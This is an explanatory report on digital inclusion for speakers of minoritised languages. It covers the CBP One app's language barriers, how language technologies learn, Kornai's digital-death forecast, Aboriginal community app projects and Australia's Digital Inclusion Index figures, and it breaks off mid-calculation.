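# Digital inclusion for speakers of minoritised languages: what language technologies can and cannot do

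## What digital inclusion means for speakers of minoritised languages

Digital inclusion means being able to access, afford and use digital technology well enough to take part in social and economic life. Most work on it deals with connections, devices, prices and skills. Australia's national index, for example, scores people on access, affordability and digital ability. Language is another obstacle, because many people can use online services only in a language they do not speak at home. Language technology, which is any software that processes speech or text, from keyboards and spell checkers to translation and chatbots, might reduce that obstacle. UNESCO's *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* is based on that hope and aims to steer such tools towards all languages, including endangered ones.

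In March 2023, a woman named Lidia was in Nogales, on the Mexican side of the border with Arizona, trying to take a selfie in CBP One, a US Customs and Border Protection app. She is Mam, one of the Maya peoples of Guatemala and southern Mexico, who have their own language. The app gave her instructions in Spanish and responded to her selfie with the word "Error", according to AZ Luminaria's *Glitchy CBP One app turning volunteers into Geek Squad support* (2023). Other Mam speakers would have been stopped before they reached the photograph, because the app was available only in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, as an Amnesty International report noted. CBP One had meanwhile become the main way to seek asylum at an official border crossing, which American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025) lists among the app's past functions. A person who read only Mam could therefore have a working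 phone and a good signal but no way to book an appointment.

On paper, the rules exempted people who could prove that a language barrier had kept them from using the app. But officials also wanted them to explain why they had found nobody in Mexico to help them, according to National Immigration Project's *The “Circumvention of Lawful Pathways” Rule Leaves Indigenous Peoples with No Pathway* (2023), a letter from advocates to the US government with 143 signatories. The letter adds that many Indigenous migrants could not read in any language, and many could not afford a phone that would run the app, or the data to use it at the border.

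### Minoritised, small and low-resource

A variety is any form of a language, including dialects and creoles, and the term is neutral about rank. A minoritised language is one whose speakers have less power or status than the speakers of a dominant language around them, however many of them there are.

A minoritised language can have many speakers, though people often hear "minoritised" as a polite word for "small". *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford University white paper by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, distinguishes minority languages, such as Basque, which a small part of Spain's population speaks, from minoritised ones, such as Cantonese in China, which has tens of millions of speakers. Nigerian Pidgin has more than 100 million speakers, but Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) describe its technological support as poor in *Designing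 Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*. Irish is endangered but has good software because the state paid for it.

Engineers more often speak of "low-resource" languages, those with little text or recorded speech to train software on. The amount of data a language has does not always match how well software supports it. Mongolian has a fair amount of text but patchy support for its script, while Welsh has modest data and solid government-backed tools. Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy (2022), in *Digitally-disadvantaged languages*, object to the term "low-resource" because it directs attention to a shortage and away from the power relations that caused it. They prefer "digitally disadvantaged", a phrase from Mark Davis, co-founder of the Unicode Consortium, the nonprofit that maintains the standard for storing the world's scripts on computers. The objection is fair, but engineers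 still need a term for a lack of data.

Contact varieties arise when speakers of different languages come together, often through colonisation. They include pidgins, which begin as a second language for everyone who uses them, and creoles, which have native speakers. Some languages that now have native speakers, such as Nigerian Pidgin, are still called pidgins.

Hutchinson and colleagues trace the creoles of northern Australia, such as Roper River Kriol, back to a mixed jargon that the British around Sydney dismissed as broken English. The jargon developed into a pidgin, which spread across New South Wales and then north with the livestock industry, where it gave rise to the creoles. Most Indigenous people in Australia now speak Aboriginal English, which came from the same history and has its own sounds, grammar and vocabulary.

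Ancestral languages are the Indigenous languages that communities spoke before colonisation. Australia had more than 400, and most are now extinct or critically endangered. A vehicular language is one that people use between communities, for trade, work or government. Kriol and Aboriginal English are vehicular languages in much of Australia. Interviewees in *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), a study of language technology for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, said that many communities rely on such languages to take part in the economy and to deal with schools and health services.

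These two definitions reflect a disagreement about what language technology should be for. Research on Indigenous languages has mostly aimed to preserve and teach ancestral ones. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that software meant to help people take part in economic and civic life has to work in the vehicular varieties. Yet most interviewees in the 2024 study said that passing on culture through language is the main motivation for the communities they work with. A dictionary app in an ancestral language may be exactly what a community asked for without helping anyone claim benefits.

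Varieties within a minoritised language also differ in status. A Cornish teacher writing for MEITS, a research project on multilingualism, describes having to rewrite all the class materials because the only textbooks in the right variety of Cornish used an outdated spelling. Fellow learners told another teacher's students that their Cornish was "wrong". Social media pages that post one translation per word make this worse, because readers assume it is the only correct one. A tool "in Cornish" or "in Breton" usually uses the standard form, which users' grandparents may not speak.

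### How the software learns

Nearly all current language software learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of the language. Developers give a program a large collection of examples, the program makes a guess for each, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to make the next guess slightly more accurate. The program therefore works well on sounds, words and constructions that were common in the examples. Its output for rare ones shifts towards the nearest common pattern, which usually belongs to a bigger language.

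For automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, the classic examples are recordings with matching transcripts. From these a system picks up which sounds go with which letters and which words tend to follow which. Transcripts are the expensive part: one minute of audio can take up to an hour to transcribe by hand, according to Pava and colleagues. Now suppose that the recordings all come from speakers of mainstream Australian English. Aboriginal English speakers often say "aks" for "ask", and a system with no examples of that may well print "axe". The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

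WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

If someone says ten words and the system gets two wrong and drops one, the word error rate (WER) is 30%. The WER can exceed 100% because words the system adds also count as errors. Every error counts equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

Machine translation (MT) converts text or speech from one language into another. It works best when trained on parallel text, the same sentences in both languages. English and French have decades of parliamentary records, while for many minoritised languages developers favour the Bible because it exists in so many languages. Pava and colleagues point out that these translations remind many communities of missionaries and colonial rule. Scripture also rarely covers everyday subjects such as bank accounts or housing forms. With too little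 training text, MT can produce output that only looks like the language. AI translations of Indigenous languages often contain inaccurate sentences and even invented words, according to High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?*, written after a storm hit western Alaska in October 2025.

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system that runs ChatGPT and other chatbots. It learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection. This doesn't require sentences paired with their translations, so a model can learn something of a language from whatever text exists, and can borrow patterns from related languages. But English and a few other languages dominate the collection, and they also shape how the model splits text into pieces, called tokens. Common English words stay whole, while words in many other languages break into fragments.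 Companies charge developers by the token, so Bengali, Amharic and Santali speakers pay at least six times more for the same task, according to Pava and colleagues. Having many speakers doesn't prevent this either, since Bengali has more than 200 million.

Language identification software detects which language a text or recording is in. It is the least visible of these technologies, but its errors can degrade all the others. Developers use it to sort material from the web into training sets, and multilingual products use it to send each request to the right model. The software is trained on examples labelled by language, so developers need some text in a rare language before they can use it to find more.

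Contact varieties are hard for language identification software because they share so much vocabulary with a dominant language. If the software labels Nigerian Pidgin as English, the pidgin's training set shrinks and the person typing it gets an English model. Code-switching, which means moving between languages or varieties in one conversation or sentence, adds to the difficulty, and most Indigenous communities are multilingual. However, *Investigating model performance in language identification* (2023) found that systems tended to do better on Mandarin speech from Singapore when it included local words like "makan" (eat, from Malay), which people there use in any language they are speaking. One would expect such words to confuse the software, because they almost never appear in recordings of people reading aloud.

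All of this contributes to a cycle that Pava et al. and Zaugg et al. both describe. People who lack tools for their language write and record little in it, which leaves too little material to train better tools.

### The tools a language needs

Pava and colleagues sort languages into five levels of digital support.

| Level | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | No sign of digital support | Muruwari |
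| Emerging | Some digital content or encoding tools | Naxi, Kunwinjku |
| Ascending | Some spell-checking, localised tools or machine translation | Hokkien, South Sámi |
| Vital | Several tools from all the levels above, plus some speech processing | Basque, Cantonese, Irish, Māori, Urdu |
| Thriving | All of these, plus virtual assistants | English, Chinese, Latin |

More than nine in ten languages fall in the bottom two levels of the scale. Latin is at the top, even though no community grows up speaking it, because the scale counts the tools available in a language rather than the people they include.

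The white paper then lists nine tools. The first five are foundations, which let people write a language on a device at all:

1. Script encoding. The Unicode Standard has to contain the writing system, or devices cannot store, display or send it.
2. Fonts that are readable and culturally appropriate.
3. Keyboard layouts and other ways of typing.
4. Entries in the Common Locale Data Repository, a shared database of formats for dates, times, numbers and plurals. Without them nobody can properly adapt an app's menus.
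5. Support for newly invented scripts, known as neographies, and for revived ones.

The other four keep people safe and able to take part once they are writing:

6. Detection of abusive language and hate speech.
7. Moderation of harmful language, spam filters, and protection against scams and other predatory practices.
8. Grammar and spell checkers.
9. Accessibility features such as screen readers, text-to-speech and captions for regional dialects.

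The list has no separate entry for machine translation or chatbots, and Pava and colleagues say it is not exhaustive. They also say that work on different tools often runs in parallel, and that one missing foundation is enough to keep a language at a disadvantage. They argue that stable keyboards, typefaces and spell checkers are still the priority for billions of people, and that advanced AI is largely irrelevant without them.

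This ordering suits a language like Urdu. Its readers prefer a flowing script called nastaʿlīq, which is hard to render on screen, and Apple used a simpler Arabic style until a viral open letter in 2014 helped persuade the company to change. The ordering suits contact varieties much less well. Aboriginal English uses the same script, fonts and keyboards as English, so on the first three items it is as well served as any language. The difficulties arise with speech technology, which matters because the variety is mainly oral and has no nationally agreed spelling. Hutchinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which both experts and communities wanted speech tools most. Some communities may also choose never to write their language. Pava and colleagues acknowledge this and describe systems that bypass writing, such as one Meta built in 2022 to turn spoken Hokkien into spoken English with no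 Hokkien text in between.

### Access, integrity and exposure

Counting tools does not show whether they are good for the people who use them. Zaugg and colleagues name three challenges for speakers of digitally disadvantaged languages: unequal access, tools that damage the integrity of a language, and exposure to surveillance and weak moderation.

A clear case of unequal access comes from Norway, a rich country with good internet. Some Sámi pupils there had to use laptops running Google's Chrome OS, which could not recognise any language outside its built-in list. A workaround gave them a Sámi keyboard but no spelling or grammar tools. The pupils had devices and knew how to use them, but they could not type properly in their own language.

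Damage to a language is harder to demonstrate. A keyboard may lack some of its letters, and poorly designed autocorrect or predictive text can erode spelling, honorifics and respectful forms of address. Zaugg and colleagues base this argument more on what could happen than on measurements, but they give one large example of technology changing how people write. The Latin QWERTY keyboard became the default nearly everywhere, and many Arabic speakers began typing Arabic in Latin letters.

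Zaugg and colleagues point to Facebook's failure to moderate hate speech and false news in minoritised languages, which has caused real harm. They also worry about surveillance, partly because the less text exists in a language, the easier it is to identify its writers. They report that US Customs and Border Protection, the agency behind the app on Lidia's phone, has secretly collected migrants' phone conversations and social media posts to inform asylum decisions. A good Mam translation system that helped a Mam speaker use the app would also help the agency read her messages.

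For that reason, Zaugg and colleagues consider refusing digital support a legitimate choice. Many Indigenous groups have adopted a related principle, Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, including recordings of their languages.

### From a tool to inclusion

A language tool reduces someone's disadvantage only if several conditions hold together:

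1. People can write or speak the variety to the device.
2. The system recognises the variety.
3. The output is accurate.
4. The tool sits inside a service that people need.
5. People can afford it and operate it.
6. They want to use that variety there.

Company announcements mostly concern the second condition, and often only nominal support, meaning that a system lists the language whether or not it works well in it. But the conditions compound. If each held for 80% of a community, independently of the others, all six would hold for about 26%. In practice the failures overlap, since people who cannot read often cannot pay for data either. The real share would therefore probably be higher, though it cannot exceed the share of people who meet the least commonly met condition.

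After Typhoon Merbok hit Alaska in September 2022, the US disaster agency FEMA paid a California company $27,800 to translate information on how to apply for aid into two Alaska Native languages. Around 10,000 people in the worst-hit region learn one of them, Yugtun (Central Yup'ik), before English. The language has an alphabet and readers, the documents were free, and people needed the money, but the text was gibberish. *Lost in translation* (2023), by the local public radio station KYUK, quotes a line that appeared in place of "State News Desk": "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain." A linguist traced the phrases to a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

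A human contractor produced the faulty translations, and the reporting does not show that a machine wrote any of them. FEMA fired the company, and a spokesperson said that nobody had lost aid because of the errors, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *FEMA fires group for nonsensical Alaska Native translations*. Still, the documents were useless to the people they were for, even though every other link was sound. FEMA now requires a second check of all translations, High Country News reports. That is an easy way to repair the third link, provided that someone who reads the language does the checking.

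The later links can break for reasons that have little to do with language. BehanBox's *How Digital Systems Are Excluding Adivasi Women from Maternity Entitlements in Andhra* (2026) follows Latha, a pregnant woman from one of India's Adivasi (Indigenous) communities, who tried to register for a maternity benefit after registration had moved fully online. She and two childcare workers travelled nearly four kilometres to find a better signal, but the login failed repeatedly. She had spent about 250 rupees by the time they gave up. Officials in her district said that around 60% of the workers responsible for these registrations lacked the reading and writing skills to manage them. BehanBox recommends apps that handle local languages, and spoken prompts might help those workers, but neither would have fixed Latha's login error.

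The last condition, that people want to use the variety there, is the easiest to forget. Zaugg and colleagues note that support does not guarantee use, because bilingual people who have gone years without it get used to doing everything online in the dominant language, and many never imagine an alternative. The team building technology for Gondi, an Indigenous language of central India, took the community seriously and tried several approaches. Yet in *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022), the team acknowledges that none of its projects had reached scale or lasting use among Gondi speakers.

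## Apps designed with remote Aboriginal communities: the Getting in Touch project

In April 2014, a group of Australian linguists invited speakers of Aboriginal languages to Alice Springs, in the centre of the country, and asked them what digital tools they would like. In *Getting in Touch*, Carew, Green and colleagues (2015) explain the reasoning behind the project of the same name.

Their argument starts with the language of the devices. Phones, games and apps in remote communities ran mostly in English, often including the menus, although many people there have another first language. Government policy meanwhile concentrated on connections and training, and paid little attention to which language people would be using once they were online. Better connections could therefore mean more hours spent in English, and faster decline for languages already in trouble. By the count that Carew and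 colleagues cite, all age groups still speak as few as 13 of Australia's 250 or so original languages. (Totals above 400 come from counting more dialects as separate languages.)

They concluded that apps built around Indigenous languages could give people a reason to build digital skills and bring the languages onto their devices. They also wanted the apps to respect local rules about who may see or share cultural knowledge, because many older people feared that the new technology would undermine their authority.

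The two benefits don't depend on each other. A game in Warlpiri might improve children's tablet skills without getting them to speak more Warlpiri, or the reverse. The article says only that such apps "may help" with digital skills and inclusion.

### Kornai's forecast

Carew and colleagues contrast their hopes with the much gloomier view of András Kornai, a Hungarian computational linguist. In *Digital Language Death* (2013), he argued that less than 5% of the world's languages could still move into digital use. He sorted languages into four classes: thriving, vital, heritage and still. Native speakers communicate online in both thriving and vital languages, but far more in thriving ones. Heritage languages, such as Sanskrit, exist online mainly as material that scholars maintain for reading. Still languages have no detectable digital presence.

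Kornai compiled a table of 8,426 languages. It covered the number of speakers, experts' ratings of how endangered each language was, the size and quality of its Wikipedia, the text that web crawlers had found, and whether a spell checker existed. He chose clear examples of each class and trained a statistical model, multinomial logistic regression, to reproduce those choices. For each language, the model multiplies the features by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for every class. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

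P(class) = exp(score for that class) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Kornai then ran the models on the remaining languages. They classified more than 8,000 as heritage or still, which he considers digitally dead. He estimates the death rate at 95.5%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, and the results barely changed when he trained the models on different examples.

Some of his cases are persuasive. Nynorsk, one of Norway's two official written standards, has state support, and its users are prosperous and have good internet connections. Yet his crawl of Norwegian websites found only 26 million words of Nynorsk, against 1,620 million of Bokmål, the other standard. This supports the first part of the Australian argument, because good connections did not get people to write much Nynorsk online.

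The forecast is less certain than its narrow error margin suggests. Kornai drew his examples of still languages from a pool of 6,541 languages that had no Wikipedia, no spell checker and no crawled text. The models then used some of the same features to classify the other languages, so they were almost certain to classify languages without those features as still. The data also describe the internet as it was in 2012 and 2013. Kornai further claims that a language in the still class can never leave it, but he supports this with history and individual cases, not with measurements over time.

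In *Assessing Digital Vitality*, Gibson (2016) considers the four classes good enough for comparing large numbers of languages but too coarse for working with a community. Kornai also came to want a more detailed classification in *A New Method of Language Vitality Assessment*, though he still expected only about 200 languages to survive digitally.

### Songs by Bluetooth

Kornai also left out mobile phone use because he had no data on it, a serious omission for remote Australia. When Carew and colleagues wrote, few households there owned a computer, but more and more people had phones and tablets, which they shared with relatives and friends and replaced often. Internet access was patchy and remained so. Featherstone and Ormond-Parker (2023) report in *'Digital inclusion' and closing the gap* that about 670 of more than 1,500 remote communities and homelands have no mobile coverage.

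People worked around this by sending files directly between phones over Bluetooth or passing USB sticks around. They exchanged songs, ceremonies, stories and videos of hunting trips. They overwhelmingly preferred Android phones, which could swap files directly, while Apple devices needed special software to load local recordings.

A web crawler would find none of this. If a young man in Wadeye, in the Northern Territory, sends his cousin a song in Murrinhpatha, he is using his language digitally, but he adds nothing to the public text that Kornai counted. Kornai would probably not see the song as evidence of digital life anyway. He argues that putting recordings of an elder's folk poetry online does nothing to bring a language into digital life, which he says requires people to communicate in it across many kinds of digital settings.

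These habits suggested that apps should use sound, pictures and icons. Many people with little or no alphabetic literacy could already navigate a phone that way, and very little of what they did on it required typing. The content also had to work without a signal. But because people shared phones and replaced them often, it was risky to keep the only copy of anything on one phone.

### What people asked for

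More than 70 people came to the two-day workshop, including the community teams, linguists, programmers, interpreters, teachers, archivists and broadcasters. The teams' languages included Burarra and Gun-nartpa, Murrinhpatha, Mawng and Kunwinjku from the north, and Kaytetye, Alyawarr, Anmatyerr, Arrernte, Warlpiri, Ngaatjatjarra, Ngaanyatjarra and Pitjantjatjara from the centre and the western deserts. Older participants had often spent years teaching in bilingual schools, and the younger ones knew how people their age used phones.

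The organisers first showed participants existing tools. Ma! Iwaidja is a dictionary app for Iwaidja, a language of the northern coast. Users can search it in Iwaidja or English, hear the words, and record new ones for an editor to check and publish. Aikuma lets people record speech on an Android phone, share it over a local network, and add a spoken translation to someone else's recording. The participants tried both apps, along with video editors and dictionary-making software, and then discussed what they would want to build.

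A young man wanted a football app with training times, fixtures and results for his local Australian Rules competition. The competition's teams follow clan and language groups, and their mascots come from traditional totems, so Indigenous words would fit naturally even if most of the text was in English. A retired teacher had already made a map of clans and country as a book and a poster, and saw that it could become an interactive app for children. One group sketched a hunting game in which players move through real country and must identify the right plants and animals. Someone else proposed replacing the sweets in Candy Crush Saga with bush fruits labelled in the local language.

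Kinship was another popular subject. Aboriginal kinship systems determine much about how people should behave towards one another, and participants imagined games in which players find their place in the system and work out how they are related to others. A group of senior women from the Western Desert had been collecting words for emotions and mental states with health workers. They decided to turn the words into an app using the software behind Ma! Iwaidja.

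After a session on dictionaries and recording tools, people mostly asked for football, maps and games. Only the mental health vocabulary was a language tool in the narrow sense, and none of the ideas needed speech recognition or machine translation. Adding a bird's name in Kaytetye to an app takes one speaker, a microphone and a photograph, so the shortage of training data that holds back other language technology hardly matters, and there is no model that could generate made-up words.

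The choice of participants shaped these answers. The organisers focused on communities where people still speak ancestral languages every day and pass them on to children. None of the languages the article names is a contact variety such as Kriol or Aboriginal English. The Office for the Arts' *National Indigenous Languages Report* notes that people also value these "new" languages as part of who they are.

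The workshop's emphasis on ancestral languages sidelined children who speak Kriol at home, even though they also find everything on a phone in English. The technology did not require this. The women who made the mental health app later helped to produce recorded meditations in Ngaanyatjarra and Pitjantjatjara, and Australian Geographic's *Aboriginal women have created a new mindfulness app in their own language* lists Kriol as the third language.

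### Build once, use often

Australia has too many small language communities for each to pay for its own software. Carew and colleagues therefore adopt the "build once, use often" principle from First Languages Australia's *Angkety map*, a 2015 guide to digital resources for language work. Programmers write one app and keep its code separate from its content. Any community can then make a version by supplying its own words, recordings and pictures.

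Building one shared app for ten languages means paying for the code once instead of ten times, though each language still needs its own content. Sharing also adds the cost of documenting the code and making it clean enough for strangers to work with. First Languages Australia expects this extra cost to be far smaller than the cost of the duplicates, and the money saved can go into recording speakers. Clean code also lasts longer. Most of the simple word games that language groups had at the time ran on Adobe Flash, which many devices no longer supported.

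A template works well when communities need to change only the content. In a bird app, for example, each bird needs a name, a picture, a call and perhaps a story in any language. Kinship is much harder to fit into a template. Carew and colleagues point out that kinship systems across the continent have some principles in common but also differ in fundamental ways, including which relatives share a term. An app that assumed eight "skin" groups would be wrong, and possibly offensive, in a community that has four. Programmers would have to change the app's structure, which would remove much of the saving from reusing a template. First Languages Australia accepts that a group should build its own tool if it can show that the existing ones don't meet its needs.

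The software behind Ma! Iwaidja was reused in apps for Gamilaraay, in New South Wales, and for languages as distant as Somali. Interest in reuse continues, and the University of Melbourne's *App teaches early literacy for East Arnhem Land children in Yolŋu Matha* reports that several other language groups want to adapt a reading app designed for Yolŋu children. It adds that most Indigenous language apps are for teaching non-Aboriginal Australians.

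### What became of the apps

The project's bird apps did best. The first, Thangkerne, came out in August 2015 for young people learning about Kaytetye, a highly endangered language. It used field-guide software from Museum Victoria, but the team moved later versions to Jila, a template that the software company ThoughtWorks had developed with the Yawuru language centre in Western Australia. The Mawng version has some 50 species, and the community of Warruwi celebrated its launch with a barbecue, according to West Arnhem Regional Council's *Warruwi celebrates new App*. Therese Ryder, an Arrernte elder and artist, paired her app with a book of her own bird paintings. Batchelor Institute's *Bird Apps* reports that Margaret Kemarr Turner, another Arrernte elder, was using hers to teach her family about birds.

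In 2015 the team was working on five more versions. The University of Melbourne's web page on the bird apps, *Getting in Touch*, lists five released apps, but only the Arrernte and Mawng apps are from that group. The other three released apps are Thangkerne, a Kune app and one for a group of languages from Victoria. Five apps is a decent result for a two-day workshop, but the page has no figures for downloads or use, and there appears to be no study of who opened the apps or what they learned.

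The mental health app, Kulila!, is slightly better documented. It contains words and phrases for feelings and behaviour in Pitjantjatjara, Ngaanyatjarra and English, with recordings. It won a national Indigenous digital award in 2017, and the Northern Territory Government's *Anangu language app a success* (2018) praised it but gave no usage figures. Later that year, Togni's *Uti Kulintjaku Project* (2018) evaluated the wider mental health project using workshop notes, observations and 26 interviews. Interviewees rarely mentioned Kulila!, and Togni could not tell how much people were using it. Health and family workers did describe using the project's other materials, including posters, picture cards and a book, and said these had changed how they worked.

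Twenty-six interviews can't show how many families had the app on their phones. But Togni was the project's evaluator and admired its work, so she had little reason to play the app down. Phone compatibility may also explain the silence. The Android version was still pending in October 2018, two years after the official launch, and the makers' page, NPY Women's Council's *Kulila! app*, offers a download only from Apple's store. If most people in these communities still preferred Android, as they had in 2015, most of them could not have installed the app.

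Carew and colleagues write that the workshop "confirmed the value" of involving communities from the start. It did show that people had good ideas and would work on them. But the researchers did not measure people's digital skills, or how much of a language they spoke, before and after they used an app, so both halves of the original argument remain untested. Commdoc, which the article mentions only in a footnote, is built for a service that people need. It plays translations of common medical terms in several Northern Territory languages during consultations.

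The gap in the evidence extends well beyond this project. First Languages Australia found "very little empirical evidence" that digital resources of any kind helped people learn a language. Ben Foley, who had helped build the first bird app, wrote in an email exchange among language workers that he knew of no research on whether the apps were effective (Foley, 2017, *List or review of language apps*). He partly blamed grants that developers have to spend within a year, which makes it hard to find out whether anybody still uses an app after its launch.

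## Measuring people: Australia's digital inclusion index

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index is a national index that measures people's digital skills, which the Getting in Touch team did not do. It gives each person a score from 0 to 100. Researchers at RMIT University and Swinburne University of Technology produce it. Telstra, a phone and internet company, pays for the main survey and has employees on the research team. The 2025 edition added a large sample of First Nations people (the researchers' term for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians), so readers can now compare those who speak a First Nations language at home with those who speak only English.

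### How a person gets a score

The total is the average of three scores, each out of 100, for access, affordability and digital ability.

Access covers how often people go online, the type, speed and data allowance of their connection, and the devices they use. The Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 17*, a government web page that describes the index, includes smart home gadgets among these devices. The access score therefore partly reflects how many devices people own.

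To measure digital ability, the researchers adapted an international questionnaire called the Internet Skills Scale. Its questions cover skills from opening files and setting passwords to adjusting privacy settings, judging whether information is trustworthy and managing smart devices. People report their own skills and confidence without being observed. If a Warlpiri speaker cannot change her privacy settings because the menu is in English, she will report that she can't, and her score will drop just as if she had never heard of privacy settings. An official who saw the score would probably offer her a course, when a translated menu might have been enough.

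Affordability used to compare the price of a good internet package with household income. Thomas, McCosker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide*, describe a new method. The package is now unlimited home broadband, plus a mobile plan of at least 61 gigabytes a month for everyone aged 13 or over. The researchers estimate what this would cost and subtract it from income:

money left = household income − broadband − (mobile plan × people aged 13 or over)

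They then convert the result into a score. The package costs about 161 Australian dollars a month for someone living alone and $1,227 for a household of 11 or more, so large households score poorly. For small households, the score depends much more on income than on prices. A person living alone on $3,000 a month has $2,839 left. If the price halved, she would have about $2,920, still far less than a neighbour on $6,000 has left.

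The *Digital inclusion gap Data dictionary* from the AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, classifies people with a total score of 50 or below as "highly excluded" and those with a score above 50 but below 61 as "excluded".

### Who answers the questions

The main source of data is a postal survey. The Social Research Centre picks addresses at random and sends a letter inviting someone to answer online. Households that have not replied get a reminder, then a 16-page paper booklet. Any adult in the household may fill it in. The *2023 Australian Digital Inclusion Index Technical Report* (Compton, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) gives a response rate of 11.4% for the main 2022 survey, with 2,968 completed questionnaires from 26,567 addresses. Statisticians weight the answers to match the population, but weighting cannot represent people who differ from everyone who replied.

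People who read little English are likely to be among those missing. Compton and colleagues list four measures for raising the response: a helpline, an email address, background material and a $10 gift card. They do not list translated forms or interpreters.

Most of the First Nations sample came from separate interviews. The 2025 index combines 3,065 replies to the postal survey with two sets of First Nations interviews, all from 2024. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Measuring digital inclusion for First Nations Australians* explains that a specialist First Nations unit at the research company Ipsos collected 1,998 interviews, about two-thirds of them face to face. The other 807 came from Mapping the Digital Gap, a project in remote communities. The main report on the First Nations results is *Counting on connectivity* (2025).

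Mapping the Digital Gap is the more intensive of the two studies. From 2022 to 2024, its researchers made 32 visits to 12 communities, including Wadeye, and worked with 44 local co-researchers. They collected 2,063 surveys and 350 interviews (Featherstone, Ormond-Parker and colleagues, *Mapping the Digital Gap*, 2025). Each community got its own results every year, along with a local digital inclusion plan. A local interviewer can also explain a question in the respondent's own language, which is not possible with a posted booklet.

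### The 2025 results

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Snapshot of First Nations digital inclusion* gives these averages. Rounding accounts for small differences in the last column.

| | First Nations people | Other Australians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 63.4 | 73.9 | 10.5 |
| Access | 64.3 | 77.2 | 12.8 |
| Affordability | 57.3 | 70.6 | 13.3 |
| Digital ability | 68.6 | 73.8 | 5.3 |

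About 41% of First Nations people fall into the two excluded groups, compared with 20% of other Australians, and 23% are highly excluded.

In the week before the survey, 92% of First Nations respondents had used the internet, so reluctance to use technology does not explain the gap. Those aged 18 to 34 averaged 78.8 for digital ability, five points above the average for other Australians of all ages. Money and connections are the bigger problems. A third of First Nations households have no fixed broadband, compared with 11% of other households, and a quarter of First Nations people have only a mobile connection.

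### The language gap in points

The snapshot also splits First Nations people by home language. Those who speak a First Nations language at home score 18.7 points below the average for other Australians, and those who speak only English score 9.4 points below it. Subtracting these gaps from 73.9 gives average scores of 55.2, which is in the "excluded" band, and 64.5, which is above it.

The gaps in digital ability are 16.2 points for language speakers and 3.8 points for English-only speakers. Subtracting these from 73.8 gives scores of 57.6 and 70.0, a difference of 12.4 points.

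These figures allow a rough estimate of how much language technology could help. Ability counts for a third of the total score, so the 12.4-point difference in ability accounts for about 4.1 of the 9.3 points between the two groups. If better menus, voice assistants and translation eliminated that difference, the language speakers' average would rise from 55.2 to 59.3, still below the cut-off of 61. Better tools might also raise access scores slightly by getting people online more often, but they would not extend phone coverage or make data plans more affordable.

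Even that estimate assumes that language causes the whole difference in ability, and the index does not show this.

### Language or remoteness?

Most people who speak a First Nations language at home live in remote Australia, where First Nations people generally score lower on the index. First Nations people score 67.7 in major cities, 6.2 points below other Australians, and 51.1 in very remote areas, where the gap is 22.8 points.

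Place alone could produce the whole language gap, even if language made no difference. If three-quarters of language speakers lived in very remote areas and the rest in cities, and only place affected scores, they would average 55.3, almost exactly the published figure. If a fifth of English-only speakers lived in very remote areas and the rest in cities, they would average 64.4, also close to the published figure. Both shares are invented, and in reality many people live somewhere between cities and very remote areas.

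There is slight evidence that the language gap is not just a copy of the remoteness gap. Ability accounts for about 44% of the gap between English-only and language speakers, compared with about 37% of the gap between cities and very remote areas. However, language speakers may also be older or have had less schooling, and either could lower their ability scores.

"Remoteness" is itself a poor explanation. Thomas and colleagues found that First Nations people in very remote areas score 19.7 points lower than other residents of the same areas. Those other residents must therefore average about 70.8, only three points below the national average for non-First Nations people. Living far from a city evidently lowers their scores very little. Some are probably well-paid workers in mining towns, which Thomas and colleagues single out as remote places with fairly high scores. The areas where First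 Nations people score badly differ in income, housing, phone coverage and language. An analyst who adjusted only for the official remoteness category would mix all of these differences together.

A better analysis would compare people in the same community, using a regression along these lines:

score = a + b × (speaks a First Nations language at home) + c × (community) + d × (age, income, household size, disability)

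Here b is the gap, in points, between language speakers and English-only speakers when everything else in the equation is equal. The Bureau of Communications, Arts and Regional Research (2024), a government research unit, has already used regressions in its work on First Nations households' internet access and telecoms spending.

Three difficulties would remain. In a community where nearly everyone speaks the local language, there are too few English-only speakers for a comparison. Children taught in a language they don't speak at home may also leave school early, in which case adjusting for schooling would remove part of the effect of language. The analyst should therefore run the regression both with and without schooling. Finally, home language is only a proxy for how easily people read English, since many speakers of First Nations languages also read it well. The survey would need to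 ask about this directly.

An experiment would be more convincing than a regression. Researchers could ask people to book a clinic appointment online and randomly give them spoken prompts in either the local language or English. If more people finish the booking with the local-language prompts, language was a barrier. The experiment would also help more in deciding which tool to build.

### Ten towns

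Towns may be the best places for the comparison, because people with different home languages share the same phone towers. In May 2026 the researchers published a supplementary report on ten regional and remote towns, with 729 First Nations surveys collected from June to September 2025, too late for the 2025 index. *Two in three First Nations households in ten regional and remote towns* (2026), a summary by the ADM+S Centre, the research centre behind the project, lists language speakers among the marginalised groups. Its headline findings do not report on them separately, but the survey data are free to download, so others could try to make the comparison.

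Across the towns as a whole, about 65% of respondents had no fixed internet at home, compared with 10% of non-First Nations Australians, and 78% relied on prepaid mobile plans. To pay for the internet, 46% had cut back on essentials, while about 19% of Australians in the national survey did so at least sometimes. Only 26% had used a generative AI tool in the previous six months, while Thomas and colleagues found recent use among 45.6% of Australians a year earlier. At that level of use, even a chatbot that spoke perfect Warlpiri would reach only a minority of the people it was meant for.

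### What "English only" hides

Neither the snapshot nor the description of the questionnaire gives a rule for classifying Aboriginal English or Kriol. For Aboriginal English, though, the published gaps are enough to work out what must have happened. The overall gap of 10.5 points is a weighted average of the gaps for the two language groups. If p is the share of First Nations people who speak a First Nations language at home, then:

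18.7p + 9.4(1 − p) = 10.5

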